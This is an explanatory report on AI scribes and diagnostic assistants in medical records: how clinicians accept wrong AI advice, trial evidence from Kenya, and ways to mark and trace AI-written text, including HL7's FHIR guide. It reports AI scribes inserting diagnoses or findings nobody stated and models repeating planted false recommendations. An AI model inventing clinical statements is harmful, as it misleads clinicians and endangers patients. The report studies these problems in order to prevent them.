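| Chanda and colleagues | 16.1 points | 18.5 points | 53% | 87.5% |
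| Cusacovich and colleagues | 17.6 points | 18.0 points | 51% | 64% |

In both experiments, wrong advice hurt slightly more than right advice helped, so the advice had to be right a little more than half the time to help overall. CORA was right much more often than that. The Spanish assistant was right only moderately more often, which helps explain why the improvement in doctors' first diagnoses was small and uncertain.

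The break-even points are less precise than they look because Chanda and colleagues give a range of 51% to 78% for how often physicians resisted wrong advice. If the gain stays the same, the break-even point could be anywhere between about 41% and 61%.

The break-even point also rises with the clinician's own skill. A doctor who is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points from advice but can lose up to 95. Physicians using CORA adopted right advice 64% of the time and abandoned correct answers 35% of the time. If she did the same, advice that was always right would add about 3 points to her accuracy, and advice that was always wrong would remove about 34. The advice would have to be right more than 91% of the time to improve her accuracy overall. This may be why the Spanish assistant seemed to make doctors worse at easy cases.

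The same suggestion feature could help a trainee diagnose an unfamiliar rash and make an experienced GP worse at diagnosing ordinary chest pain. A practice therefore can't decide whether to turn the feature on from a vendor's overall accuracy figure alone. It would need to know how often the suggestions are right in the cases where its clinicians would use them, which might be harder than average.

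The calculation treats every error as equally serious, although some would matter more to a patient than others. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, CORA's right answers produced a net gain of 104 correct decisions, and its wrong answers produced a net loss of 17. CORA would therefore do more harm than good if the average error it introduced were more than about six times as harmful as the average error it prevented. That could happen if it mostly stopped doctors from confusing one harmless rash with another but sometimes persuaded them that a melanoma was benign. Exam-style questions can't measure how likely this is.

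### A trial with real patients

The strongest evidence on patients' outcomes comes from Penda Health's network of private primary care clinics in Kenya. Clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma, see most of the patients. Penda's software, AI Consult, automatically checks what the officer types into the record. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical one, along with its advice.

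*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) first studied the tool in 39,849 visits. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The research team included staff from Penda and from OpenAI, whose model the tool uses.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial in 16 of the clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and analysed the results for 9,347 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription.

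Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. That range corresponds to between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They found no harm caused by the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

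The tool had a clearer effect on the notes. Family physicians reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds of a better rating for the recorded diagnosis were 74% higher with AI Consult. But the officers could copy its suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may have been the model's own writing. The trial found no significant improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition. The tool may have improved the officers' notes more than the care they gave.

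The officers usually did not follow the software's advice in full. The reviewers examined 1,000 cases with a red alert and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the officer's response was justified in only 28% of cases.

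Since most of the advice was sound and the officers seldom followed all of it, many of the unjustified responses were probably failures to act on good advice. Similarly, in the 61 cases mentioned earlier, physicians kept a wrong answer after CORA had shown them the right one. Making clinicians more suspicious of AI in general could therefore do harm, because they would reject more good advice as well as bad.

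### Older models and rarer errors

The models in these studies were well behind the best ones available in late 2026.

| Study | Model | How the advice reached the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | The physician consulted the model |
| Qazi and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o | The physician could choose to read it |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | It appeared on screen during the consultation |
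| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | It appeared beside the record |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout | It appeared after the physician had answered |

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and has since replaced it with several generations of stronger models. Chanda and colleagues chose Llama-4 Scout because a clinic could run it on its own computers, and they also tested other models without a physician. On open-ended questions from recent case reports, CORA answered 62.2% correctly with Llama 4 and 80.5% with GPT-5. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later and stronger model, came first on every measure in Bokov and colleagues' comparison of AI second opinions on difficult cases, and OpenAI has released even stronger models since.

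Older models give wrong advice more often, so the experiments that used them probably understate how much clinicians could gain from a current model. A model's age matters less for estimating how clinicians respond to an error, particularly when researchers inserted the error themselves. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial of warning cues, used the newer ChatGPT-5.1 but put deliberate errors into half of the model's recommendations.

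A better model makes fewer errors, but each one may be harder to catch. A clinician's main warning that the advice is wrong is her own disagreement with it, and this warning becomes less reliable as the model improves. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first in 219 decisions. The physician was right in 48 of them (22%).

If the same physicians used a model that was right 98% of the time, and their own accuracy stayed the same both on the questions it got right and on those it got wrong, the model would be right and the physician wrong in about 260 of 1,000 decisions. The reverse would happen in only about 10. A physician who disagreed with the model would therefore be right about 4% of the time, so deferring would usually be sensible, although always deferring would mean accepting all of the model's errors.

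Software could help by warning the clinician when its answer is doubtful. One common method is to ask a model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, tested this with small language models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. On 746 questions, all eight first answers agreed, but 100 of these unanimous answers were wrong. A stronger model would make fewer such mistakes, but a clinician who relied on agreement would still get no warning of them.

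In this example, patients would still be better off with the more accurate model, even if physicians accepted every error it made. CORA's wrong answers led physicians to abandon a correct answer in 2.3% of all decisions. If a model were wrong 2% of the time and physicians always deferred to it, that figure would be about 1%. The danger is greater if the remaining errors are concentrated in one group of patients, such as people with an uncommon disease, because a model could be right 98% of the time overall and still mislead clinicians about most of that group.

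### When the suggestion is already in the note

None of these experiments tested a suggestion that was already part of a draft note. In the Kenyan trial, the advice appeared next to the record, so an officer's own diagnosis stayed the same unless she changed it. But if a scribe's draft already includes "Stable angina", a GP who signs it without editing adds that diagnosis to the record.

A suggestion in a note could also be more influential for other reasons. The physicians using CORA had already committed to an answer, so they could compare the advice with it. The GP in the chest-tightness example had not named a cause. If she asked the software what might explain the man's symptoms, she would read the reply as an answer to her question. If she found the diagnosis in the draft, she might assume that she had said it, especially after a long clinic.

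But a diagnosis without supporting evidence could also be easier to reject. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment rarely gave up a correct answer when CORA's citations did not seem to support the alternative, and "Stable angina" has no citations. This would protect the patient only if the GP noticed that the words were a suggestion and questioned them.

The closest evidence is the simulation in which most physicians left a wrong diagnosis in an AI-drafted reply to a patient, but it had no comparison group of physicians working without drafts.

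In the Spanish simulation, when the assistant's suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave a matching first diagnosis in 57% of consultations. The software also generated suggestions for the unassisted consultations without displaying them, and when these were wrong, doctors still gave the same diagnosis 40% of the time. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so it is uncertain whether seeing a wrong suggestion had any effect in that study.

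A direct test would have three groups of clinicians conduct the same simulated consultation and then review a draft note. The first group would see a wrong diagnosis under "Assessment", the second would see the same diagnosis in a separate panel, and the third would see a blank assessment and no suggestion. Comparing the signed notes would show how many wrong diagnoses came from the suggestion, and how many more clinicians accepted it because it was already in the note.

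## Why does it matter which words came from an AI?

A hospital doctor who reads "Stable angina" in the GP's signed note cannot tell that the scribe added it. In *Tracing the Pen*, Nargesi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI content in medical records should be traceable because it could otherwise blend with what clinicians write. According to *The charting front just got louder*, a blog summary of their article, a reader may need to know who wrote a passage, who reviewed it and which parts they edited.

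Knowing which words came from an AI matters for several reasons, and they call for different kinds of marking. A line at the top of the note saying "drafted with AI" would serve few of them.

### Where a reviewer should look

Marking AI text could direct the signing clinician's attention to the sentences most likely to be wrong, but not when a scribe drafts the whole note, because then every sentence is marked. At the rate Asgari and colleagues found, about one in 68 of those sentences would contain a hallucination.

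It would be more useful to mark only the sentences that software can't match to the transcript or the record, which should include lines like "stable angina." Suppose the software flagged 80% of hallucinations and 5% of sound sentences (both rates are invented). In a typical note of 29 sentences, it would flag about two, and roughly one in five flagged sentences would be a hallucination. Marking so few sentences could save the reviewer effort that marking everything would not.

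Even good flags can't reveal an omission, such as the father's heart attack, because they only mark existing text. The reviewer might also read the unflagged sentences less carefully, and in this example those sentences would contain one in five of the hallucinations.

Labeling AI-generated text could plausibly help clinicians find errors in notes, but no trial published by early December 2026 appears to have tested whether it does.

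### Observed or only generated

"No chest pain" in a note normally means that the clinician asked and the patient said no. A later reader may therefore consider heart disease less likely. If an AI scribe wrote the phrase only because such notes usually include it, it contains no information about the patient. The same is true of the invented "no masses found" in Ontario's test of scribes.

This reader cares about the basis for the statement, which is a separate question from who typed it. An AI scribe's accurate record of a patient's "no" is well supported, unlike last week's examination pasted in by a doctor.

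Even before AI scribes, readers of medical notes had trouble knowing where the words came from. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 173 notes that resident doctors wrote in an American intensive care unit in 2022. The physical examination section contained copied text in 76% of the notes, and in 10% it was entirely another author's text. In one error the paper describes, a doctor carried forward the statement "No new imaging" from a note written two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-ray studies in the previous 24 hours.

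This argument applies to copied text as much as to AI text. The hospital's Epic record system already logs the source of every character in a note, and Grattan and colleagues used this log to highlight the copied passages. So recording where text came from is feasible, at least within one system.

### Two opinions or one repeated

Doctors reasonably become more confident in a diagnosis when a colleague reaches it separately. That confidence is misplaced if the colleague only accepted what an AI had written.

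Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of angina, or odds of 1 to 9, before anyone gives an opinion. Suppose also that an opinion in favour of angina is five times as likely if he has it as if he doesn't. Each independent opinion in favour then multiplies the odds by 5.

| Opinions in favour of angina | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One | 5 to 9 | 36% |
| Two, independent | 25 to 9 | 74% |
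| Two, but the second repeats the first | 5 to 9 | 36% |

The scribe might suggest angina, and the GP might sign the note without considering the diagnosis. A hospital doctor would then see what looks like a GP's opinion. If her hospital's software processed the GP's note and also suggested angina, she might think that a colleague and the software had each reached that diagnosis. She would estimate the probability of angina at 74% when the evidence supported only 36%, and might stop looking for other causes of the man's symptoms.

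Many real cases fall between full independence and pure repetition. Suppose the scribe and the GP would each, on their own, suggest angina in 50% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't, which again gives a factor of 5. But half the time, the GP accepts the scribe's suggestion without thinking. When the scribe has suggested angina, she will then agree in 75% of patients who have it and 55% of those who don't. Her agreement multiplies the odds by only 75/55, or about 1.4, raising the probability of angina from 36% to 43%. Although she uses her own judgement half the time, her agreement loses most of its value as evidence because the reader can't tell which notes reflect that judgement.

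This doesn't imply that an AI's opinion is worth less than a doctor's. A very accurate model's opinion might justify a factor of 20, but the reader should still count it only once. Even two careful opinions are rarely fully independent, since both may depend on the same story about the stairs and the landing.

If the record showed that the scribe had written "Stable angina" first, the hospital doctor would know not to treat it as the GP's separate conclusion. She still would not know whether the GP had thought about the diagnosis before signing, unless the record also showed whether the GP had entered her own assessment before seeing the suggestion.

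### How copying spreads an error

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analysed 104 million notes written at one US health system between 2015 and 2020. It counted words as duplicated if they belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of the words were duplicates. About 46% of the duplicated text matched a note by a different author, although shared templates may explain some of that. The share of text that was duplicated rose from 33% in notes written in 2015 to 54% in notes written in 2020.

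If other clinicians copied "Stable angina" from the GP's note, the diagnosis could soon appear in five notes by four authors. A new reader might take this as broad agreement. Correcting the original note would leave the copies unchanged, and Steinkamp and colleagues warn that errors can spread until there are too many copies to correct.

MDLinx's *'Please, please proofread your AI notes'* describes a patient who says that other clinicians copied errors from AI notes into their own, and that this caused difficulty with a medical leave claim. This is only one account, but it fits the evidence on how much clinicians copy.

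Grattan and colleagues found 521 errors in copied text, affecting 149 of the 173 notes (86%). Of these, 320 were omissions, such as a plan that did not mention an antibiotic the patient was receiving. The other 201 were wrong or outdated statements. These figures probably overstate the problem for a GP's records, because the condition of patients in intensive care changes quickly, so copied text soon becomes outdated. One person reviewed all the notes and looked only for errors in copied passages, so the study can't show that copied text is less accurate than typed text.

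Banning copying would not be a good solution. Steinkamp and colleagues consider copying a rational response to record systems that scatter a patient's history across hundreds of notes. Corby and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 clinicians and students for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*. The interviewees valued copying tools for efficiency and communication but also reported errors and risks to patients.

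AI scribes could make the spread of errors harder to detect. Steinkamp and colleagues found duplicated text by looking for matching runs of ten words, which works when a sentence has been pasted. If a scribe rewords a diagnosis from an old note, there may be no such match. An investigator could not reliably trace the new sentence to the old note later, so the software would have to record the source when it writes the sentence.

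Someone investigating a wrong diagnosis needs to know where it first appeared and which later notes copied it. If the scribe misheard a word, its maker may need to improve the speech recognition, but changing the scribe won't help if a doctor pasted an old entry. If a faulty update caused the error, a record of which software version wrote each note would let the hospital find the other patients affected. This use of provenance doesn't depend on how readers react to labels, because the information can stay hidden until someone needs it.

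### When the next reader is another AI

AI tools now read medical records as well as add to them. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested whether an unsupported diagnosis in a note would reappear when another AI summarised the record. They used the records of 300 hospital patients from before AI documentation was introduced. An AI model added a diagnosis to an existing note, wording it as an unresolved possibility. The diagnosis appeared nowhere else in the record. Other models then summarised the hospital stay twice, once from the record with the added diagnosis and once from the same record without it.

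The main model repeated the diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% of cases when it does not. Five other models had rates between 2.5% and 31.2%. The models almost always described the diagnosis as possible rather than confirmed. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the problem.

A clinician on the research team examined 24 of the added diagnoses and judged that 14 were unsupported by the record. Seven of the 14 reappeared in the summary, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in the patient's care.

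In another part of the study, adding AI-written summaries to a record made later AI summaries slightly worse. But when an AI reworded human notes and kept their content, the later summaries were no worse than with the original notes. The harm came from the content of the AI text, not its style. So it may be much more important to mark statements that no person made than sentences an AI only reworded. Liu and colleagues did not test whether marking the added diagnosis would stop other models from repeating it.

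AI models also repeat false statements that did not come from an AI scribe. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study of nine language models in which researchers added one fabricated recommendation to real discharge summaries. One such recommendation was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk, and several models accepted it as ordinary medical advice. Identifying the AI-written sentences in a record would not protect a model from a human error in the same record.

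Developers may also train new models on records that contain AI text. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version of this in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained a first generation of models on real medical documents, and each later generation only on the output of the one before. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from a sample of the generated radiology reports. The rate of falsely reassuring reports on patients with life-threatening disease also tripled to 40%. Combining real data with quality filtering preserved much more variety, but generating more synthetic data did not prevent the decline.

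Hospitals are unlikely to create such a closed loop, because human-written notes will remain in the data and clinicians correct some errors before signing. The text experiments also used small models, including GPT-2, which is years out of date. In *Clinical Model Autophagy*, Shih (2026) proposes marking every AI-assisted entry so that developers can exclude those entries from training data, but acknowledges that harm to patients from this loop is still theoretical.

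As scribes spread, excluding every AI-assisted note would remove much of what records contain about recent patients. If the marks applied to individual sentences, developers could keep the patient's own words and leave out the diagnosis no one spoke. Shih also points out that marking where text came from does not establish whether it is correct, so developers would still need to check quality.

### Can clinicians recognise AI text unaided?

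The available experiments suggest that clinicians can't reliably recognise AI text themselves, which makes labels more necessary. Clough, Sparkes and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming healthcare documentation*, showed five GPs 50 discharge summaries based on invented cases, half written by ChatGPT and half by junior doctors. The GPs recognised 13 of the 25 AI summaries and mistook eight of the doctors' summaries for AI. Their overall accuracy was 60%, too close to 50% in such a small sample to rule out guessing. A detection tool did worse, rating all the AI summaries "very unlikely" to be AI-generated.

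In the Swedish study *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) asked 43 psychologists and psychotherapists to judge answers to letters in a newspaper advice column. They correctly identified the author as AI or a human expert 45% of the time. The researchers had made the task harder by removing obvious signs of AI writing, such as bullet points.

Text from newer models is no easier to recognise. In *Confidence without consensus?*, eight urologists read 60 research abstracts, 45 of them written by AI models, and correctly identified 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones. They identified only 40% of those written by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

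None of these studies used notes drafted by an AI scribe. A doctor who knows how a colleague writes might do better, and the note's template could reveal that a scribe drafted it. But the doctor would still have to work out which sentences the colleague had changed or added, which is probably harder than judging a whole document.

### How a label changes the reader's judgement

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), an experiment from before ChatGPT, tested whether physicians treat advice differently when they think it comes from an AI. 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each diagnosed eight chest X-rays using written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

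Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it had the AI label, but the label did not make them noticeably better at rejecting wrong advice. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly between labels, and the label did not significantly affect diagnostic accuracy in either group. Wrong advice misled many physicians under both labels. In both of the cases with wrong advice, 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis.

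In a later experiment, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians instead rated advice more highly when it had an AI label than when it had a human one. They were most accurate when the advice had an AI label and came with annotations on the X-ray. All the advice was correct, so the experiment didn't test whether a label helps physicians reject errors. The two results suggest that physicians don't always distrust advice with an AI label.

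Neither experiment closely tests labels in notes. The participants always knew they were reading advice, and the label changed only its supposed source. In a note, the reader would also learn from a label on "Stable angina" that the line was a suggestion. That might have a larger effect, so Gaube and colleagues' finding is not good evidence that labelling notes would be useless.

### Objections to marking AI text

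Some clinicians would object that a signed note is the clinician's own, whatever software helped to write it, and that nobody labels sentences that came from a template. Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?* reports that a committee at UC San Diego Health decided to label AI-drafted replies to patients, although members had pointed out that clinicians already used other documentation shortcuts and it was not obvious why this one needed disclosure.

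The objection is right about who takes responsibility for the note, but a signature is a poor guide to what the clinician knew. *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* describes one physician who assumed that the scribe accurately recorded consultations in languages the physician did not speak. The signature on such a note would look the same as any other. A later reader who knew that the account came from the scribe, and that the physician had not understood the patient, could ask the patient again. Recording the origin of templates and pasted text too would be more consistent than ignoring the origin of everything.

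Physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study kept most of the wording of a typical draft, so most of the text still had one clear origin. This counters another objection, that most text ends up mixed because clinicians edit what the scribe writes. Careful review is harder to identify, because a sentence that the clinician checked and left alone looks the same in the edit history as one she never read. Provenance based on edits will therefore understate the contribution of careful reviewers.

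Readers will probably stop noticing a banner that appears on every note. Visible marks would be more informative if software reserved them for a few important cases, such as a diagnosis nobody stated, and showed the source of other text on request. However, readers might then assume that unmarked text came from a clinician, so they would need to know what the absence of a mark means. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), when a label contradicted the true source of a face, viewers' responses were more consistent with the label. Looking at faces is very different from reading notes, but the result is a reason to worry about wrong or missing marks.

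Marking could also cause unfair distrust. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, 276 clinicians each read about a fictional physician and rated the physician's clinical skill on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.93 for a physician who did not use AI, 4.99 for one who used it to verify decisions and 3.79 for one who relied on it as the main tool. The descriptions concerned medical decisions, so a doctor who used AI only to write notes might lose less respect. But if labelling is voluntary, a doctor who expects to lose respect has a reason to hide her use of AI. Automatic marking would remove that option, and a mark that appears in most colleagues' notes should carry less stigma.

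In Franke Föyen and colleagues' study, clinicians rated answers an average of 3.75 out of 5 for scientific quality when they believed an expert had written them and 2.93 when they believed an AI had. This gap is weaker evidence of bias against AI than it looks, because the clinicians were guessing who the author was and may have attributed the answers they disliked to the AI.

Experiments that assign the label avoid this problem, and they show slightly lower ratings for advice labelled as AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, 1,050 participants in the first study rated medical advice with a human, an AI or a combined label. They found it less reliable and less empathic with the AI label than with the human one, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The combined label did no better than the AI label. This is awkward for UC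 San Diego Health, whose label tells patients that part of the message "was generated automatically" and that a named physician reviewed and edited it. The label also doesn't show which part the AI wrote.

Most patients seem to tolerate disclosure. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,455 people about replies to patients' messages. Respondents rated the AI's replies 0.30 points higher than human ones on a five-point satisfaction scale. They were less satisfied when they learned that an AI was the author, but more than 75% were satisfied whoever the author was. *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* describes focus groups whose participants wanted to know when AI had contributed to their care, in some cases before they saw the doctor.

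A hospital could avoid the small loss of satisfaction by not telling patients about AI, but it would be withholding something they want to know. Leaders at UC San Diego Health also thought that patients might notice the change in a doctor's style and doubt that the replies were authentic. Many of the benefits of provenance don't require labels that patients can see. An investigator can trace an error, and a developer can filter training data, using information that doesn't appear in the text of a message.

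Doctors may also fear that marking AI-generated text will invite blame. If the record showed that the GP had signed "Stable angina" without changing it, a patient's lawyer could argue that she had not read the draft properly. But the record would also show that the words came from the scribe. Without the marking, the note would be evidence that she had made the diagnosis herself, and she might have to defend it.

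## How can AI-generated content be marked and traced in a record?

The simplest mark is a line at the foot of a note saying that AI helped write it. More detailed methods mark individual sections, sentences or data fields, and the most detailed method records every change between the draft and the signed note. Readers can learn more from detailed marks, but these are also easier to lose when a note moves to another system.

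### From a footer to a full edit history

Suppose the GP's signed note about the man with chest tightness ends with "Drafted with AI and reviewed by the clinician". A hospital doctor reading this would know that a scribe was involved, but not whether it wrote "Stable angina". The footer would also be the same whether the GP rewrote every line or signed the note without reading it.

Labels on separate sections are more informative. If "Assessment" has an AI label and "Plan" does not, the hospital doctor has a reason to be careful with the diagnosis. But the software needs a rule for edits. If it removes the label after any change, the scribe's assessment will look like the GP's own work even if she only corrected a comma. An assessment she wrote from scratch will still look like the scribe's if the software never removes the label. Wording such as "AI draft, edited by clinician" avoids both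 mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the clinician corrected a comma or changed the diagnosis.

Software could mark single sentences or data fields, which would show that "Stable angina" was an AI suggestion and leave the patient's account of the stairs unmarked. Edited lines are still hard to mark. If the GP changes the line to "Possible stable angina", she has added only one word, but it changes the meaning. If she deletes a wrong line, the patient is safe, but the mark is deleted too, so nobody who later checks the scribe's accuracy can see that it made the mistake.

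A full edit history records the draft, each change, and who made it and when. An investigator could see that the scribe wrote "Stable angina" at 10:42 and that the GP added "Possible" at 18:40, after a day of other patients. Epic's record system already keeps part of this history by logging the source of every character. However, few clinicians have time to read an edit history during a visit, and it can't show which unedited sentences the GP read.

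### Recording AI involvement in FHIR

A mark can carry over from one record system to another only if both systems use the same format for it. HL7, an organisation that develops standards for exchanging health data, proposes such a format in its draft guide *AI Transparency on FHIR*. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is HL7's common format for exchanging health data. It divides a patient's record into units called resources, such as a test result, a diagnosis or a document. Each resource has named fields, so software from different companies can find the same information in the same place.

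Under the guide, software that uses AI to create or change a resource must add a label to a field at the top of the resource. The label is the code AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". It shows that AI was involved in some part of the resource, but not which part, which product was used, or whether a clinician checked the result. An earlier HL7 draft also included codes for details such as clinician review, but HL7 removed them.

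The software can also label individual fields. In one of HL7's examples, the only fields in a diagnostic report with AI labels are the conclusion and its code. These field labels are optional, and the resource as a whole still needs its own label.

For anything more detailed, the guide uses a separate resource called Provenance, which is also optional. It can hold:

- the resource that the AI created or changed
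- the time when this happened
- the AI system involved, with its maker and version
- the input, such as the instructions to the model and the patient data it received
- the people involved, including anyone who verified the result

The entry for the AI system can link to a model card, a document that describes how developers trained a model and what its limits are. From January 2025, US rules required certified record software to give users similar information about predictive tools such as sepsis alerts, with 31 details about each tool, including its known risks and how well it performed. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the federal government finalised a rule in October 2026 that ended this requirement. American hospitals that want model cards may therefore have to ask for them in their contracts.

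### The angina suggestion, before and after confirmation

FHIR represents a diagnosis as a resource called a Condition. Suppose the scribe creates one for "Stable angina" on 3 March, and the GP leaves it in the record as unconfirmed. A week later she sees the patient again, now with his test results, and confirms the diagnosis. The data could then look like the example below, in which the product name is invented.

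| Information | AI entry, 3 March | After the GP confirms, 10 March |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Stable angina | Stable angina |
| Status | Unconfirmed | Confirmed |
| Label | AIAST | AIAST |
| Author | ScribeCo, version 4.2 | ScribeCo, version 4.2 |
| Verifier | None | The GP |
| Input | Transcript of 3 March, instructions to the model | The same, plus the test results the GP used |

The status is an ordinary FHIR field for diagnoses, and the last three rows come from Provenance. The label stays after the GP confirms the diagnosis because the AI produced the original entry. A hospital doctor could therefore see that the scribe suggested angina and the GP agreed a week later. If the GP had entered angina herself before seeing the suggestion, her entry would have an earlier time and no AI label, and the doctor could treat it as a separate opinion.

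If the software recorded only what the guide requires, the hospital doctor would see the AIAST label in both columns but no author, verifier or input. The status field would be the only sign that the GP had confirmed the diagnosis, and even a full Provenance record can't show how carefully she did so.

The example also works only if the diagnosis has its own resource. A scribe often files a note as one block of text, which FHIR treats as a single field. The software can then label the whole document but not the words "Stable angina" within it. The same diagnosis could therefore be labelled in the record's problem list but unmarked in the note.

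### Tracing a faulty model

Suppose a hospital discovered that version 4.2 of its scribe often added diagnoses nobody had mentioned. It could list the affected resources by searching for every Provenance entry that named this version. HL7 describes the same kind of search for a faulty input, such as a badly worded instruction to the model or an unreliable document. The entries found would need review, though many may be correct. If entries carried only the AI label, the search would return every AI entry from every product and version.

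An audit log records who or what opened which data. *AI Assisted Patient Appointment Traceability* (2025), a blog post by one of the guide's contributors, gives the example of an AI that searches a patient's full history and then uses only part of it. The audit log would include the whole search, while Provenance would list only the data that the AI used. For the man with chest tightness, the two together might show that the scribe had opened an old entry about his father's heart attack but not used it. That would help explain an omission, although software can log what it gave a model much more reliably than what influenced the model's answer.

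In the blog post, the hospital stores the AI's own analysis in the patient's record. In the current guide's revised version of the scenario, the hospital discards that analysis and keeps only the clinician's report, with Provenance naming both the clinician and the AI. This keeps the record shorter. But if the AI had suggested angina and the clinician had adopted it, a later reader would learn that AI assisted with the report and might not learn whether the AI or the clinician first suggested the diagnosis.

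Scribes also tend to use one model for the transcript and another for the note, so the product name won't show which model introduced an error. In August 2026 the guide's contributors said it did not yet cover such chains. Malte Sussdorff, a German developer and early adopter of the guide, dealt with this by saving the transcript as a separate resource with its own Provenance.

### Who uses the guide

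At an HL7 test event in September 2025, one system labelled AI-altered data and another recognised the labels, according to the *Connectathon 40 Track Report* (2025). At least nine people took part. HL7 members voted on a draft guide in early 2026. In the latest version, from late October 2026 or later, HL7 calls the guide a standard for trial use but says this version is not an authorised publication.

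Sussdorff's product is the clearest case of live use. Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026) reports that two German practices with about ten doctors were using it. The software turns speech into text, removes identifying details, and has a language model propose entries. The doctor approves the entries before the software saves them with Provenance. Sussdorff was also building a display with an "AI assisted" tag beside each affected field, which doctors could click to see the details. He said the implementation took about a day.

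No major record system appears to have announced support for the guide by early December 2026. A likely reason is that nobody requires the guide and it isn't final. Its contributors work almost entirely unpaid. The technical work is probably not the main obstacle if one developer could add support in a day, although a large hospital system would need far more testing.

The guide would leave gaps even if it were widely adopted. It covers only data in FHIR, while many hospitals also exchange records in two older HL7 formats, CDA and version 2. It also relies on each system to declare its own use of AI, because HL7 leaves detection out of the guide's scope. If a doctor pasted text from a chatbot into a note, the record system would not label it unless the system had some other way to identify the text as AI-generated.

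HL7 defines AI broadly, as any computer logic that could affect confidence in the data, so its AI label could become too common for readers to notice. Software could still use the label to filter entries.

### Source links and the recordings behind them

Most of these marks identify the author of the text, whereas a source link leads to the evidence for it. The software creates these links by matching each sentence in the note to a passage in the transcript, either while drafting or in a second pass, and storing that passage's position. In the chest-tightness note, "resolve with rest" would link to the patient's remark about stopping on the landing.

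"Stable angina" has no such passage, and the missing link could be the GP's best clue that nobody said it. This works only if the software can leave a sentence unlinked. If it always picks the closest match, it may link "Stable angina" to the remarks about the stairs, making the suggestion look better supported than it is. Like other marks on existing text, source links can't reveal an omission.

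Links to the transcript are not enough for a scribe that also uses older notes. HIT Consultant reports that Oracle's scribe drafts hospital notes partly from earlier days' progress notes and overnight events. A sentence based on an old note would need a link to that note, and ideally to whatever that note was based on. If the link stopped at the old note, the clinician could check a copied mistake against it and find that the two agreed.

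A source link also stops working once the health service deletes the recording and transcript, which happens after 30 days in the network that Aslim and colleagues studied. Deleting recordings protects patients' privacy, because a consultation may include remarks about relatives, domestic abuse or other matters that the doctor would never write down, and a stolen recording exposes all of it in the patient's own voice. In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, the lawyer Jim Flynn warns that keeping too much also creates litigation risk. He would decide what belongs in the record by asking whether an AI output materially informed or documented a clinical decision.

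Shah, his colleague, divides the material into three groups. Clinician-reviewed content goes into the medical record, drafts and advice follow a retention policy, and system logs and confidence scores go into separate technical files. This is a sensible way to keep notes readable, and Provenance could be stored in the technical files. But both lawyers advise health-care organisations, whose interests can differ from a patient's. A transcript that could be used against a hospital in court may also be the only proof that a patient never said what is in the note.

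A health service could also keep part of the material, although each option loses something:

- If it deleted the audio and kept the transcript, voices would be safer, but nobody could discover that the software had heard "I do not" as "I do".
- If it kept only the passages with source links, readers could still check what is in the note. The father's heart attack would be gone, because no sentence in the note refers to it.
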